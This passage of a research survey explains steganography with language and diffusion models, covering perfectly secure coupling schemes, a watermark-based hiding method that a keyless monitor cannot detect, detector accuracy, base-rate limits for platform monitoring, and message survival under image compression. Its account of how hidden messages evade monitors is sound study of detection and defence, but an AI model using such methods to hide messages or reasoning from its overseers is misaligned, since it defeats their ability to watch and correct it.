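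Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' own method aims at perfect security in Cachin's sense. It uses a coupling, a joint distribution that links two random quantities without changing the probabilities of either. In the two-word example, let the common word be A and the rarer one B. If the message bit is 0, the program always writes A. If the bit is 1, it writes B four times out of five and A otherwise. A then appears with a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and B with 0.4, exactly as in ordinary text. A recipient who sees B knows that the bit was 1. After A, the bit was 0 with a probability of five in six, and the recipient needs later words to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Each word carries about 0.61 bits on average, compared with 1 bit in the crude scheme, but the counting detector can no longer distinguish the output from ordinary text.

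They prove that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message with the cover distribution. They also prove that the coupling with the smallest joint entropy carries the most information. This is because the information a text conveys about the message equals the entropy of the message plus the entropy of the text, minus their joint entropy, and perfect security fixes the first two. In the example, coupling a longer stretch of the message at once brings the capacity close to the entropy of the choice, 0.97 bits.

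Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so in practice it is too slow for large problems. Fast approximations come within one bit of it and still preserve both sets of probabilities exactly, so they lose some capacity but no security. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this perfectly secure method with a speech generator, an image generator and GPT-2, and it generally carried more bits per step than less secure methods.

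Discop, which Ding and colleagues published in 2023, also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at every step, but its method is simpler. Suppose both sides derive the same random number between 0 and 1 from their key, and the program writes the word A if the number is below 0.6 and the word B otherwise. To hide a 0, the program uses the number as it is. To hide a 1, it first adds 0.5 and, if the sum reaches 1, subtracts 1. The new number is as random as the old one, so A and B keep their probabilities. The recipient knows the original number and can work out which word each bit would produce. For 80% of numbers the two words differ, so the recipient can tell which bit was hidden. For the rest the words are the same, and both sides know that no bit is hidden in that word.

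All these methods require the recipient to reconstruct the model's probabilities, and so usually to know the prompt. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) removes this requirement by adapting a watermark. The program derives its random numbers from the key and the current bit of the message. The recipient computes the numbers for both possible bits and checks which set fits the words better. Once the fit is good enough to rule out chance, both sides move on to the next bit. In Zamir's example, Llama 2 writes an email asking a professor for an easier exam. More than a hundred words of the email carry ten bits, which spell the user's initials.

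Zamir proves that an efficient monitor without the key cannot distinguish the altered model from the original, even if it can question both any number of times and base each question on earlier answers. If the key alone fixed the random numbers, the same question would always get the same answer, and a monitor could detect the change by repeating a question. Zamir's program therefore starts each answer with genuinely random choices. Once the opening contains enough entropy to make its repetition practically impossible, the program uses it along with the key to generate all later random numbers. Even light editing can destroy the message, and the method cannot hide anything in short or very predictable answers. If entropy is spread fairly evenly through an answer, the payload grows in proportion to the answer's length.

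Newer schemes cannot improve on a divergence of zero, so their designers have worked on speed, capacity and reliability. According to Yan and colleagues, the computation the coupling method needs per token rises with the number of candidate tokens and doubles with each bit added to its block size. The computation needed by SparSamp, published in 2025, does not depend on the number of candidates, and that needed by Yan and Murawaki's range coding, from 2026, does not depend on the block size. Both keep the divergence at zero. Reliability has proved harder, because the message can be garbled if the recipient splits the text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues still regard combining exact probabilities, error-free recovery and low computation as an open challenge. They note that SyncPool achieves the first two but needs more computation than the fastest alternatives.

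### Whose writing the text has to match

In each of these proofs for language models, "ordinary text" means the model's own output. A monitor who reads someone's messages instead compares them with what that person would normally write to that recipient. Kaptchuk and colleagues acknowledge that Meteor's output is indistinguishable from model output that carries no hidden message, but not from real communication.

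The size of the gap follows from Cachin's formula. A perfect scheme's stegotexts have exactly the model's distribution, so they diverge from a person's normal writing by the same amount as the model's normal writing does. The two-word table can illustrate this. Suppose a person uses the words in a ratio of 60 to 40, and a model uses them equally often. If that person starts sending text from a perfect scheme, every figure in the table stays the same, and a monitor who knows the person's habits will notice the change within a thousand words. The monitor will have found that a machine wrote the text, but nothing in the text shows whether it also carries a message.

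Better models narrow this gap but probably cannot close it. In Quanta Magazine's 2023 article *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Cachin said that a perfect simulation of human writing was not feasible. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, said that nobody will ever have an exact model of such material. In 2010, Ker asked how anyone could ever know that a real system was perfect. There is no published table of probabilities for a person's writing, which changes with mood, recipient and subject.

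The usual reply is that the cover need not be human writing. Kaptchuk and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that sending model output was already normal in some settings, such as automated news articles and computer art, and that their method could be used there immediately. Machine-written text has since become common in emails, reviews, customer service and elsewhere. Fridrich told Quanta that "everything depends on what will be typical," and when innocent people also send machine-written text, a monitor has little reason to suspect a message just because a machine seems to have written it.

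The reply is sound only when the sender could be expected to use a model on that particular channel, and the general popularity of chatbots does not establish this. A shop could be expected to answer its customers with a chatbot. If a man has written to his brother in his own clumsy style for ten years, model-written messages from him would be unexpected, at least at first.

The model must also be typical. Most innocent users send text from a few commercial assistants, whereas the methods with the strongest proofs generally need an open-weight model. Text that matches a small base model perfectly may still stand out among answers from a commercial assistant. The proofs also take the prompt as given, so they don't protect a sender who writes about unusual subjects. The proofs for language models don't cover the timing or number of messages either, although Hopper and colleagues included timing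 in their definition of a channel and warned that a monitor might analyse it.

Editing creates a subtler difference. People who use a chatbot for correspondence often ask for a second version, cut a paragraph or correct a name before sending. With most of these methods, a sender who did the same would damage the hidden message. Unedited model output is unusual on a channel where people normally revise, and over many messages a monitor could in principle measure that too. The reply is therefore strongest where software sends a model's answers straight to the reader, as an automated help desk does, because the model's distribution is then the cover distribution.

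## How well detectors find hidden messages in text

Linguistic steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages in text. It is provably impossible only when the scheme is perfect and the monitor expects text from the same model. Many schemes are imperfect, and monitors often expect human writing, so researchers build detectors and measure their accuracy. In recent tests, detectors based on large language models classified roughly 70% to 99% of texts correctly, and did best on long texts from older schemes. A platform could not count on the same accuracy, because most tests compare model-written texts that hide messages with ordinary human writing, so a detector can do well merely by recognising a machine's style. In addition, half of the texts in a typical test carry messages, whereas hardly any would on a real platform.

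### A score and a threshold

Yan and colleagues define a detector as a function that gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. The detector learns to score texts from examples that researchers have labelled as ordinary or as stegotexts. In use, it gets a single text, without a message-free version for comparison.

Stegotexts tend to score higher than ordinary texts, but the two ranges usually overlap, so any threshold causes some errors. A lower threshold catches more stegotexts but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent texts that the detector flags. Most papers combine both kinds of error in one figure, accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly. If half the texts are stegotexts, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. On the same mix, a detector with 90% accuracy might miss a tenth of the stegotexts and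 flag a tenth of the innocent texts, or it might miss a fifth of the stegotexts and flag no innocent texts. The second detector would be far more useful to a platform with millions of innocent users.

### What gives a text away

Early detectors counted words and short phrases (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *GSDFuse*, 2025). These counts can expose synonym swapping because it changes how often rare words occur. Since 2019, most detectors have been neural networks that learn the signs of a hidden message from examples. Yan and colleagues describe some that model how likely each word is given the words before it, and others that look for unusual combinations of neighbouring words.

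A stegotext can stand out by being too predictable as well as by being odd. Bai, Yang and colleagues measured the perplexity of film reviews in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024). Reviews by people averaged 254, while those that hid a message with Huffman coding averaged 119, which means they were more predictable. This is probably because such schemes pick from a shortlist of likely words. Reviews that used arithmetic coding averaged 262, much closer to the human figure.

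A weak model that uses only its most likely words writes smoothly, but its text is more predictable than human writing. If it uses unlikely words as often as people do, its text matches human writing statistically but rambles and makes little sense. Researchers call this conflict the Psic effect, short for "perceptual-imperceptibility and statistical-imperceptibility conflict". Ziegler and colleagues ran into it with GPT-2.

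### Language models as detectors

Bai and colleagues reasoned that a language model might detect rambling that a purely statistical detector missed. They trained two open models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama and Bloomz, to classify texts as steganographic or ordinary. To reduce the computation needed, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small add-on less than a thousandth of the model's size. They generated the steganographic texts with copies of GPT-2 that they had trained on human-written tweets, film reviews and news articles, which also supplied the ordinary texts.

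Without the training, the two models were right 43% to 56% of the time, about the same as random guessing. ChatGPT, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, was right 49% to 70% of the time. After training, Llama did better than all the earlier detectors in the comparison.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, trained two versions of Llama 2 to detect hidden messages. The first writes out whether a text contains one. The second has an extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text directly into a probability, which halves the training time and gives similar accuracy. The table shows the percentage of texts classified correctly by the second version, alongside the results of Bai and colleagues. Adaptive dynamic grouping sorts the possible next words into groups of nearly equal probability, and the message determines which group is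 used.

| Detector | Hiding method | Film reviews | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector, as tested by Bai and colleagues | arithmetic coding | 74 | 71 | 68 |
| Bai and colleagues (Llama) | arithmetic coding | 89 | 88 | 79 |
| Bai and colleagues (Llama) | adaptive dynamic grouping | 89 | 88 | 78 |
| Bai and colleagues (Llama) | Huffman coding | 91 | 90 | 82 |
| Tang and colleagues (Llama 2) | arithmetic coding | 97 | 98 | 92 |
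| Tang and colleagues (Llama 2) | Huffman coding | 98 | 99 | 94 |

The two teams used different stegotexts, so the lower rows overstate the progress between them. When Tang and colleagues ran the earlier Llama detector on their own texts made with arithmetic coding, it scored 93% on film reviews, 95% on news and 78% on tweets.

Tweets are the hardest in every row, probably mainly because they are short. They averaged about ten tokens, while the reviews and news sentences averaged about 25. When Bai and colleagues sorted their results by length, accuracy was below 80% for texts of fewer than ten tokens and at least 90% for texts of more than twenty, and the detector made no errors on texts of more than seventy. Longer texts provide more evidence, as the theory predicts for an imperfect scheme. Tweets are also more varied and fragmentary than reviews, so an odd one stands out less.

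Newer stegotexts are harder to detect. Tang and colleagues also tested their detector on texts from LLsM, a scheme that uses a large language model trained on text by GPT-4. Accuracy fell to between 69% and 84%, depending on the settings. It fell to about 68% when they mixed texts from several settings, which a monitor who does not know the sender's method would have to expect. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 made almost no difference.

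The drop in accuracy could be due to smaller payloads as well as better writing. The older texts hid five bits per word and the newer ones only one or two, and hiding fewer bits usually disturbs a text less. Within the newer texts, going from one bit per word to two raised accuracy from about 70% to more than 80% in two of the three settings, but lowered it slightly in the third. The tests do not separate the effect of the payload from that of the model.

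All these detectors and most of the hiding schemes use models that are now far behind the best. A stronger model might detect subtler faults in a stegotext, but it would also make fewer faults when writing one. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

### Facts and conversations

Some detectors look for factual errors. *STLC-KG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which Steve Jobs introduces new technology at the launch of the iPhone 5. The sentence is fluent, but Jobs died in October 2011 and the phone came out in September 2012. The paper's detector looks up words from the text in ConceptNet, a database of more than 28 million statements about how everyday concepts are related, and links them to related concepts in a graph. A neural network analyses the graph, a Chinese-English language model (ChatGLM2-6B) analyses the text, and the detector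 combines their results.

Wang and colleagues tested their detector on stegotexts generated by GPT-2, which hid between 3.5 and 3.9 bits per word. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of stegotexts caught. Without the graph, the detector's language model scored 69% to 70% on tweets of about nine words, 70% to 74% on film reviews of about 24 words, and 76% to 79% on news texts of about 30 words. They report that adding the graph improved detection on all three kinds of text and also helped several older detectors.

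The Jobs example nevertheless suits the method poorly. ConceptNet is described as concentrating on ordinary words rather than names, so it probably doesn't contain the date of a product launch. More generally, people misremember dates, and language models make false statements even when no message is hidden. An error is evidence of a hidden message only if hiding messages makes errors more common, and a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities does not change how common they are.

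A short post contains little to analyse, but it may look strange as a reply to the post above it. The GSDFuse detector treats an online discussion as a tree, with a branch for every reply, and scores each message using its words, the neighbouring messages and the shape of the whole discussion. It is a graph neural network, a type of program that passes information along the links between items. Hidden messages are rare in such discussions, so Kaibo Huang and colleagues added extra stegotext examples during training so that the detector would not learn to call everything innocent. They report that it outperformed earlier detectors on discussions from Reddit, X and Weibo, at several payloads and with different proportions of stegotexts. In 2026, Huang and other colleagues presented another detector that uses the relationships between social media texts. Yan and colleagues class both as graph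 networks, not as detectors based on large language models.

### What the tests measure

The August 2026 survey by Yan and colleagues covers 60 detection methods. Of these, 46 used a collection of tweets from 2009, 43 used film reviews from 2011, and 31 used a news collection from 2017. Sharing data makes methods easier to compare, but all three collections are older than ChatGPT, so their ordinary texts include none of the chatbot-assisted writing now common on platforms. Only five of the 60 methods can use large language models: the three detectors from the teams of Bai, Tang and Wang, the ChatGPT experiment, and a 2026 method by Sofia Barlow that combines several kinds of features.

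The usual test has a more serious flaw. Researchers take sentences from one of these collections as the ordinary texts, then give the opening words to a language model, which continues them while hiding a message. The resulting stegotexts differ from the ordinary texts both in carrying a message and in being written by a machine. A detector can use either difference, and researchers can't tell from its accuracy which one it used.

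Bai and colleagues trained a general detector on film reviews and tweets, then tested it on reviews with messages hidden by Discop, a zero-divergence scheme that was not in its training data. The detector was still 85% accurate. It flagged 76% of the Discop texts and 5% of the reviews that people had written.

The result is compatible with the theory because the detector had learned to recognise GPT-2's writing. Innocent reviews generated by the same copy of GPT-2 with the same settings would follow the same distribution as the Discop texts, so the detector should flag about 76% of them too. Such a detector could be useful on a channel where everyone writes their own text, but on a platform full of chatbot text it would mostly flag people who use chatbots without hiding anything.

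A fairer test would compare stegotexts with message-free texts that the same model generated from the same prompts. For imperfect schemes, this would measure how detectable the hiding itself is, which the standard test cannot do.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. The general detector flagged 3% and 5% of innocent texts in two sets of film reviews, 12% in news, and about 22% each in tweets and a collection called Commonsense. A platform that adjusted the detector on reviews and then ran it on tweets would flag more than a fifth of its innocent users' posts.

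Designers of hiding schemes tend to test their work against weak detectors. According to Yan and colleagues, the five detectors that designers use most often date from 2019 and 2020. Tang and colleagues compared the most basic of these, a simple network called FCN, with their own detector. On the newer stegotexts, FCN was right only 51% to 60% of the time, while their detector was right 69% to 84% of the time. A scheme can therefore pass the usual test and still be fairly easy to detect.

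### Plausible texts with misplaced surprises

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, examined how plausible texts with hidden messages are, but did not train a detector. In their method, a language model writes a new text on another subject, choosing words that match the original's pattern of expected and unexpected words. In one example, a text attacking Julius Caesar was hidden in a recipe for roast boar.

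They collected 1,000 Reddit posts and comments, cut each to 85 tokens, and calculated the probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to it. The texts had to be the same length because every extra token makes a text less probable. They then chose three of the posts as originals, one of average probability and the others two standard deviations above and below the average. They made 100 stegotexts from each original, using a different prompt each time. The probabilities of the stegotexts all fell within the range of the real posts, while those of random sequences of English words fell outside it.

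That range is wide, however, because people on Reddit write in very different ways. Norelli and Bronstein found that, within this range, the model usually rated the original as more probable than the stegotexts made from it. They got the same result when they used a different model, Phi-3, to calculate the probabilities.

The cause is positions where one word is almost certain. After a sentence saying that Britain was invaded twice by "Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%. Ordinary output would nearly always continue with that word, but a stegotext does so only if the original text used the model's first choice at the same position. Norelli and Bronstein found that only about 40% of the tokens in an article from *The Economist* were the model's first choice. A stegotext based on that article would therefore miss "Caesar" about 60% of the time, and any other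 word would be at least 19 times less probable. The stegotext uses first choices as often as the original does, but many of them fall where dozens of words would do and even the likeliest has a low probability.

A monitor usually has only the stegotext and cannot compare it with the original. But a monitor with a similar model could check for surprising words where another word was almost certain. The Reddit test does not rule out such a detector, because it compared only the total probability of each text, and a text can have an ordinary total even if it contains such words. Comparison with the original can also fail, since some prompts produced stegotexts about as probable as the original.

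The method also fails when the original text is hard to predict. A string of 32 random-looking characters turned the boar recipe into nonsense, and a sonnet in Roman dialect produced a garbled description of Oxford. An encrypted message would presumably cause the same problem, because it also looks random. Schemes such as Discop, by contrast, depend on random-looking bits to keep the text natural.

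### What human readers notice

Researchers seldom ask people to read stegotexts. Yan and colleagues find that most papers on hiding schemes include no human evaluation. Norelli and Bronstein say people find both the original and the stegotext plausible, but the two researchers judged the quality themselves when they compared the output of six models. Bai and colleagues likewise give their own opinion that very short stegotexts are almost impossible for people to recognise. In their examples, "Yep thats a good thing" carried hidden data, while "Lol" and "Yay" did not. Their detector correctly flagged the first and passed "Lol", but it wrongly flagged "Yay".

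The study by Ziegler and colleagues is an exception, but its judges rated how plausible the sentences were, not whether they hid something. Judges might rate a dull chatbot answer with no hidden message as implausible and a well-written stegotext as plausible.

To measure how well people detect hidden messages, an experiment would have to show readers texts from one current model, half of them containing messages, and ask which ones do. If the scheme were perfect, readers could only guess, as could any other detector. It is not known whether they would do better than guessing against imperfect schemes. This matters in practice because platforms often rely on human reviewers to check what a program has flagged.

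### Ten messages in a million

Suppose a platform handles a million messages, ten of which hide something. Its detector catches 95% of stegotexts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is better than any of the rates reported for the general detector above. It will catch nine or ten of the hidden messages, but it will also flag 1% of the innocent ones, or about 10,000, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

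This is a base-rate problem. The detector is good, since an alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden message by 95. But those odds start at about one in 100,000, so an alarm raises them only to about one in a thousand. A test with equal numbers of stegotexts and innocent texts conceals the problem, because about 99% of this detector's alarms would then be correct.

The result is worse with measured error rates. With the general detector's results for Discop and people's film reviews, the platform would catch seven or eight of the ten messages and flag about 53,000 innocent ones. With the false-alarm rate for tweets, it would flag about 217,000 innocent messages.

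For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Raising the threshold might achieve that, though the detector would miss more stegotexts, but the usual tests are too small to confirm it. Bai and colleagues tested their general detector on 1,000 innocent texts of each kind. A detector that flagged none of 1,000 innocent texts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 false alarms in a million messages.

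Checking the alarms by hand would not help much. A reviewer can usually tell whether a message flagged by a spam filter is spam, but a possible stegotext looks like a product review or a remark about the weather, and the reviewer cannot establish without the key whether it contains anything else. The platform would have to decide what to do about 10,000 flagged users without ever learning which nine or ten had hidden messages in their text.

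### Counting alarms by account

A platform can also combine the evidence from all the messages an account sends. How much this helps depends on how the hidden messages are spread out and on why the detector makes mistakes.

Suppose that the million messages come from 10,000 accounts, with 100 messages each, and that one account sends all ten hidden messages. The detector still raises about 10,000 false alarms, but that is only one per innocent account on average, while the guilty account will have about ten alarms. If the platform investigates only accounts with eight or more alarms, it will find the guilty one about 99% of the time. If false alarms occur at random, the chance of investigating any innocent account is less than one in ten.

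If ten accounts send one hidden message each, most of this advantage disappears. A guilty account has about two alarms on average, compared with one for an innocent account. Investigating every account with at least two alarms would catch about six of the ten senders, but it would also mean investigating about 2,600 innocent accounts.

Both calculations assume that false alarms occur at random, but they are likely to cluster, because a detector that misclassifies one message from a person will often misclassify the next. This could happen because the person writes poetry, is new to the language or uses a chatbot for everything. In an extreme case, all the false alarms might come from 100 innocent accounts, with every message from them triggering one. The false-alarm rate would still be 1%, but these accounts would have 100 alarms each and look far guiltier than the real sender, who has ten.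 The Discop result suggests that detectors partly respond to machine writing, so pooling could single out the people who rely most on AI.

Comparing each account with its own past could reduce this problem. Tang and colleagues mention a 2023 detector, UP4LS, that builds a profile of each user. Another alarm means little if a user's messages have always triggered them, but a sudden run of alarms on a previously quiet account shows that something has changed, though the person may simply have started using a chatbot. Pooling messages doesn't help detect a zero-divergence scheme on an account where model-written text is normal.

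An account also leaves evidence outside its texts. *Behavioral Security in Covert Communication Systems* (2019) analysed 317,375 tweets that 1,147 active Twitter users posted in one month. As a group, the users posted in regular patterns, and their posts were often related to what they had written shortly before. An account that posts at unusual times or jumps between unrelated subjects could therefore attract attention even if none of its messages looks suspicious. A scheme that only makes the wording look natural does not disguise this behaviour, though the behaviour is weak evidence of a hidden message because people have many reasons to change their habits.

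## Hidden messages in generated images

A generated picture can hide far more than a page of text can. Recent detectors do no better than guessing against the best schemes if the pictures with and without messages come from the same model. However, platforms often compress and resize uploaded pictures, and a message must be much shorter to survive this.

Images have more room for hidden messages than text does because they contain more values. A small image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, whereas a short paragraph has about a hundred tokens. Most of the pixel values can also change slightly without any visible effect.

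### Changing the pixels of an existing picture

The older way to use this room is to alter a finished picture. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 142 and 143, so a program can store one bit in each value by making it even for a 0 and odd for a 1. The small picture could then hold 24,576 bytes, or about 4,000 words of plain text. But Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Plug-and-Hide* that even small payloads of this kind leave statistical differences that a trained detector may find. Ker and others worked out the square-root law for this setting.

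Newer systems use neural networks to hide a whole picture inside another of the same size. The result looks normal, but hiding so much data leaves strong traces. Mallet (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, treated the two pictures as mixed signals, like two voices in one recording, and used a standard technique to separate them. Using just eight numbers that summarise the separated signals, a detector classified up to 84.6% of pictures correctly. An older, more elaborate detector got over 99% right. Mallet also notes that the extraction networks use no key, so a monitor with the same network could also recover the hidden picture.

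### Letting the message choose the noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and convert it to pixels at the end.

The noise is random anyway, so a message can determine it, just as it can determine the random choice of words. In the simplest form of the method that Zhu and colleagues describe, a 0 makes a number in the noise negative and a 1 makes it positive, while its size stays random. Ordinary noise follows the normal distribution, a bell curve symmetric around zero. Since the bits of an encrypted message are equally often 0 and 1, the numbers still follow that curve exactly. To hide two bits per number, the program divides the curve into four slices of equal probability, at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and each pair of bits determines which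 slice the number comes from.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the noise keeps its normal distribution however many bits each number carries. The model processes this noise like any other, so the pictures have the same distribution as its ordinary output. The recipient runs the model backwards, from picture to noise, and works out which slice of the distribution each number came from.

Running the model backwards is only approximate, and saving the picture rounds its colour values. A number that began just above zero may come back just below it, and the recipient then reads the wrong bit. To reduce such errors, the program can avoid values near the borders between slices, which leaves gaps in the curve. But ordinary noise has no gaps, so the proof no longer applies.

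Zhu and colleagues measured this trade-off and compared their method with six others, including the two in the table below. Diffusion-Stego, by Kim and colleagues, comes in several versions. One uses normal noise, and another limits every number in the noise to two values that are easy to tell apart. Generative steganography diffusion, or GSD, hides the message in the frequencies that make up the noise. All the schemes in the table hid three bits per pixel, and the figures are percentages.

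| Scheme | Faces, 64 × 64 pixels: bits recovered correctly | Faces: detector's accuracy | Bedrooms, 256 × 256 pixels: bits recovered correctly | Bedrooms: detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Hide, no gaps | 86.9 | 50.6 | 79.5 | 49.7 |
| Plug-and-Hide, with gaps | 92.8 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| Diffusion-Stego, normal noise | 86.2 | 50.8 | 79.5 | 50.0 |
| Diffusion-Stego, two values | 98.1 | 99.7 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
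| GSD | 98.8 | 50.2 | 94.1 | 50.6 |

The detector, a neural network called UCNet, was trained on 5,000 pairs of images and tested on another 1,000. Generative models had produced both images in each pair, but only one contained a hidden message. So, unlike detectors in most tests on text, UCNet could not succeed just by recognising machine-made content.

The detector was right only about half the time against the schemes with exactly normal noise. For these schemes, the proof is better evidence than the test, because 2,000 pictures are too few to distinguish 50% accuracy from 51% or 52%. Their weakness is that many bits come out wrong, a fifth of them in the bedroom pictures, so the sender would have to use much of the payload for error correction. If the errors are independent, a code that works on the recovered bits can deliver at most about 27% of the payload, or some 6,600 bytes per picture,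 which is enough for more than a thousand words.

GSD appears to avoid the trade-off, since it recovers nearly all the bits and the detector does no better than chance. However, its noise is only approximately normal, because each number is the sum of many small contributions, and such a sum comes close to the bell curve only when it has enough contributions. Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels had too few, and the detector reached 64.5%. The case for GSD's security in larger pictures therefore rests on this approximation and on one detector's failure. Zhu and colleagues also ran every test themselves, including those of the rival schemes.

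Jois, Beck and Kaptchuk (2023), in *Pulsar*, instead hide the message in the small amount of fresh noise that some diffusion models add while they generate a picture. They report that the design leaves the distribution of the pictures unchanged, and they measured an average payload of about 320 to 613 bytes per picture, in less than three seconds on a laptop. At the rates given earlier for text, hiding 320 bytes would take about 700 tokens from Llama-2-7b and nearly 10,000 from an assistant at its most predictable.

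*Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026) uses Pulsar to pass messages through public platforms for AI-generated pictures. According to a summary of the results by Lantern, a project that develops tools against internet censorship, a compressed 300-word message requires six pictures and takes about 90 seconds to send and about 30 seconds to receive.

### Looking for the message in the noise

A monitor with the same model can also run it backwards and examine the noise. If a scheme distorts the noise, a large picture gives more evidence than a small one, as with text. Zhu and colleagues showed this by applying a standard test for the normal distribution to the noise before any picture was made from it. Without gaps, about 95% of samples passed, the share expected of truly normal noise. With very small gaps and three bits per pixel, 849 of 1,000 samples passed at 32 by 32 pixels, 405 at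 64 by 64, and none at 128 by 128.

A real monitor sees only the picture and can make only a rough estimate of the noise from it. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) measures how much that estimate can reveal. It examines a scheme by Hu and colleagues that hides 16,384 bits in a picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for each number in the latent. The recipient reads about 97.5% of the bits correctly, and detectors applied to the finished picture do not find the message.

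The scheme's flaw is that the noise vector always has the same length. This length is the square root of the sum of the squares of the vector's 16,384 numbers. It is always exactly 128 in Hu's scheme, whereas for ordinary noise it is usually close to 128 but varies a little from picture to picture. Running the model backwards to recover the noise adds errors that hide most of this difference, so the measured variance is 5.50 for pictures without messages and 4.91 for pictures with them.

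The test based on this difference is almost worthless on a single picture, but it becomes useful when the monitor can examine many pictures that either all carry messages or all carry none. The table shows the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of messages missed, so 50% is no better than guessing. The monitor can recover the noise more accurately when the model takes more steps.

| Steps the model takes | Error with one picture | Error with 10 pictures together | Error with 100 pictures together |
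|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

So even with a hundred pictures, the monitor is wrong about a third of the time. Levecque and colleagues found that the monitor doesn't need to know the prompt, which would make the test easier to apply. But they also found a simple repair, giving the noise a random length with the right distribution. The monitor's error then returned to 50%, and the recipient could still read 97.5% of the bits. They conclude that the repaired noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise, although their experiment tested only its length.

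A scheme can thus pass every test on finished pictures and still have a detectable flaw. Finding such a flaw helps monitors detect hidden messages in pictures that people have already sent, but a sender who learns of it may be able to remove it without any drawback.

### From photographs to synthetic pictures

Researchers developed most detectors of hidden messages in images using camera photographs, and there seems to be no published test of whether these detectors also work on generated pictures. There is good reason to doubt that they do. A camera's sensor and software leave faint patterns in every photograph, and a detector learns to find even fainter disturbances in them. A generated picture has different patterns, which the detector was not trained on.

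The nearest evidence comes from *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight detectors against twelve hiding methods, seven for pictures and five for text. The detectors were almost perfect on the kinds of pictures and methods they were trained on, but did much worse on a new collection of pictures, an unfamiliar kind of payload or a new hiding method. Most of the hiding methods worked well on new pictures without further training. Detectors trained on photographs will probably also do much worse on synthetic pictures, since switching between picture collections causes such a drop.

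A monitor can retrain the detector on generated pictures. This is in one respect easier than retraining on photographs, because a monitor who has the sender's model can produce as many innocent examples as the detector needs, as Zhu and colleagues did. Retraining helps against schemes that distort the noise, but not against those that leave the distribution unchanged. The two-valued version of Diffusion-Stego distorts the noise, and the retrained detector caught it almost every time.

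On a platform, though, pictures come from many models and model versions, and users crop or retouch them. Each source has its own patterns, and the monitor rarely knows which one produced a given picture. Sun and colleagues found that a detector needs only milliseconds per picture, while some hiding methods took up to 153 hours to train. They conclude that the defender's main difficulty is collecting representative examples. The growing variety of synthetic pictures makes this harder, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

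Synthetic pictures are also becoming too common for it to be practical to suspect a picture just because AI made it, as *Steganography Beyond Space-Time with Chain of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues. The base-rate problem applies to images too, since few pictures on a platform are likely to carry hidden messages.

### What survives compression

The high payloads in the first table assume that the recipient gets exactly the file that the sender saved. Zhu and colleagues used PNG, a format that preserves every colour value. *Generative image steganography with minimum distance guidance*, published in 2026, reports that most generative schemes work only before the colour values have been rounded to whole numbers, so they fail with ordinary image files, even PNGs. *ASIR*, which proposes a scheme for diffusion models, reports that the model itself also greatly weakens the message when it removes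 the noise and converts the latent to pixels, so a sender has to choose between a large payload and a robust one.

A platform damages the message further when it compresses or resizes the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which is also where pixel-altering methods put their bits. Resizing replaces pixels with averages of their neighbours, much as blurring does. A message in the starting noise is more likely to survive, because the noise also shapes the larger features of the picture, which compression preserves.

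People usually make such a message robust by repeating it. In a separate test with a version of Stable Diffusion, Zhu and colleagues hid only 256 to 1,024 bits and repeated them throughout the noise. If the latent has 16,384 numbers, as in Hu's scheme, each bit of a 256-bit message appears 64 times, and the recipient can take a majority vote among the copies. The table gives the average share of bits recovered correctly from 1,000 pictures. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower values mean stronger compression.

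| Treatment | 256 bits | 512 bits | 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| Strongest blur tested | 96.6% | 91.5% | 83.4% |
| Strongest cropping tested | 87.1% | 78.3% | 71.2% |

Ordinary compression did little harm to the shortest message. At quality 50 it left between one and two wrong bits out of 256, which a modest error-correcting code could repair. The longest message had about 57 wrong bits out of 1,024. Cropping did more harm because it removes part of the picture.

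This robustness reduces the longest message to 128 bytes, compared with 2,048 in Hu's scheme. It also reduces security, because Zhu and colleagues used gaps in the noise to reduce errors. They presented this as a watermarking test, where the mark need not be secret, and did not measure how easily a detector could find it. In their other tests, with slightly smaller gaps, the detector classified between 53% and 75% of pictures correctly. The figures for payload, reliability and security therefore come from different versions of the method, and no version in these tests was best on all three.

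Sun and colleagues sent pictures with hidden content through real social media platforms. The hidden content often survived light compression, but strong compression could destroy it. When the researchers trained a hiding method on simulated compression, it recovered part of the content it would otherwise have lost. The processing that platforms already do for other reasons will therefore stop many fragile messages, but it is not a dependable defence against a method designed to withstand it.

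### Messages that AI models drew

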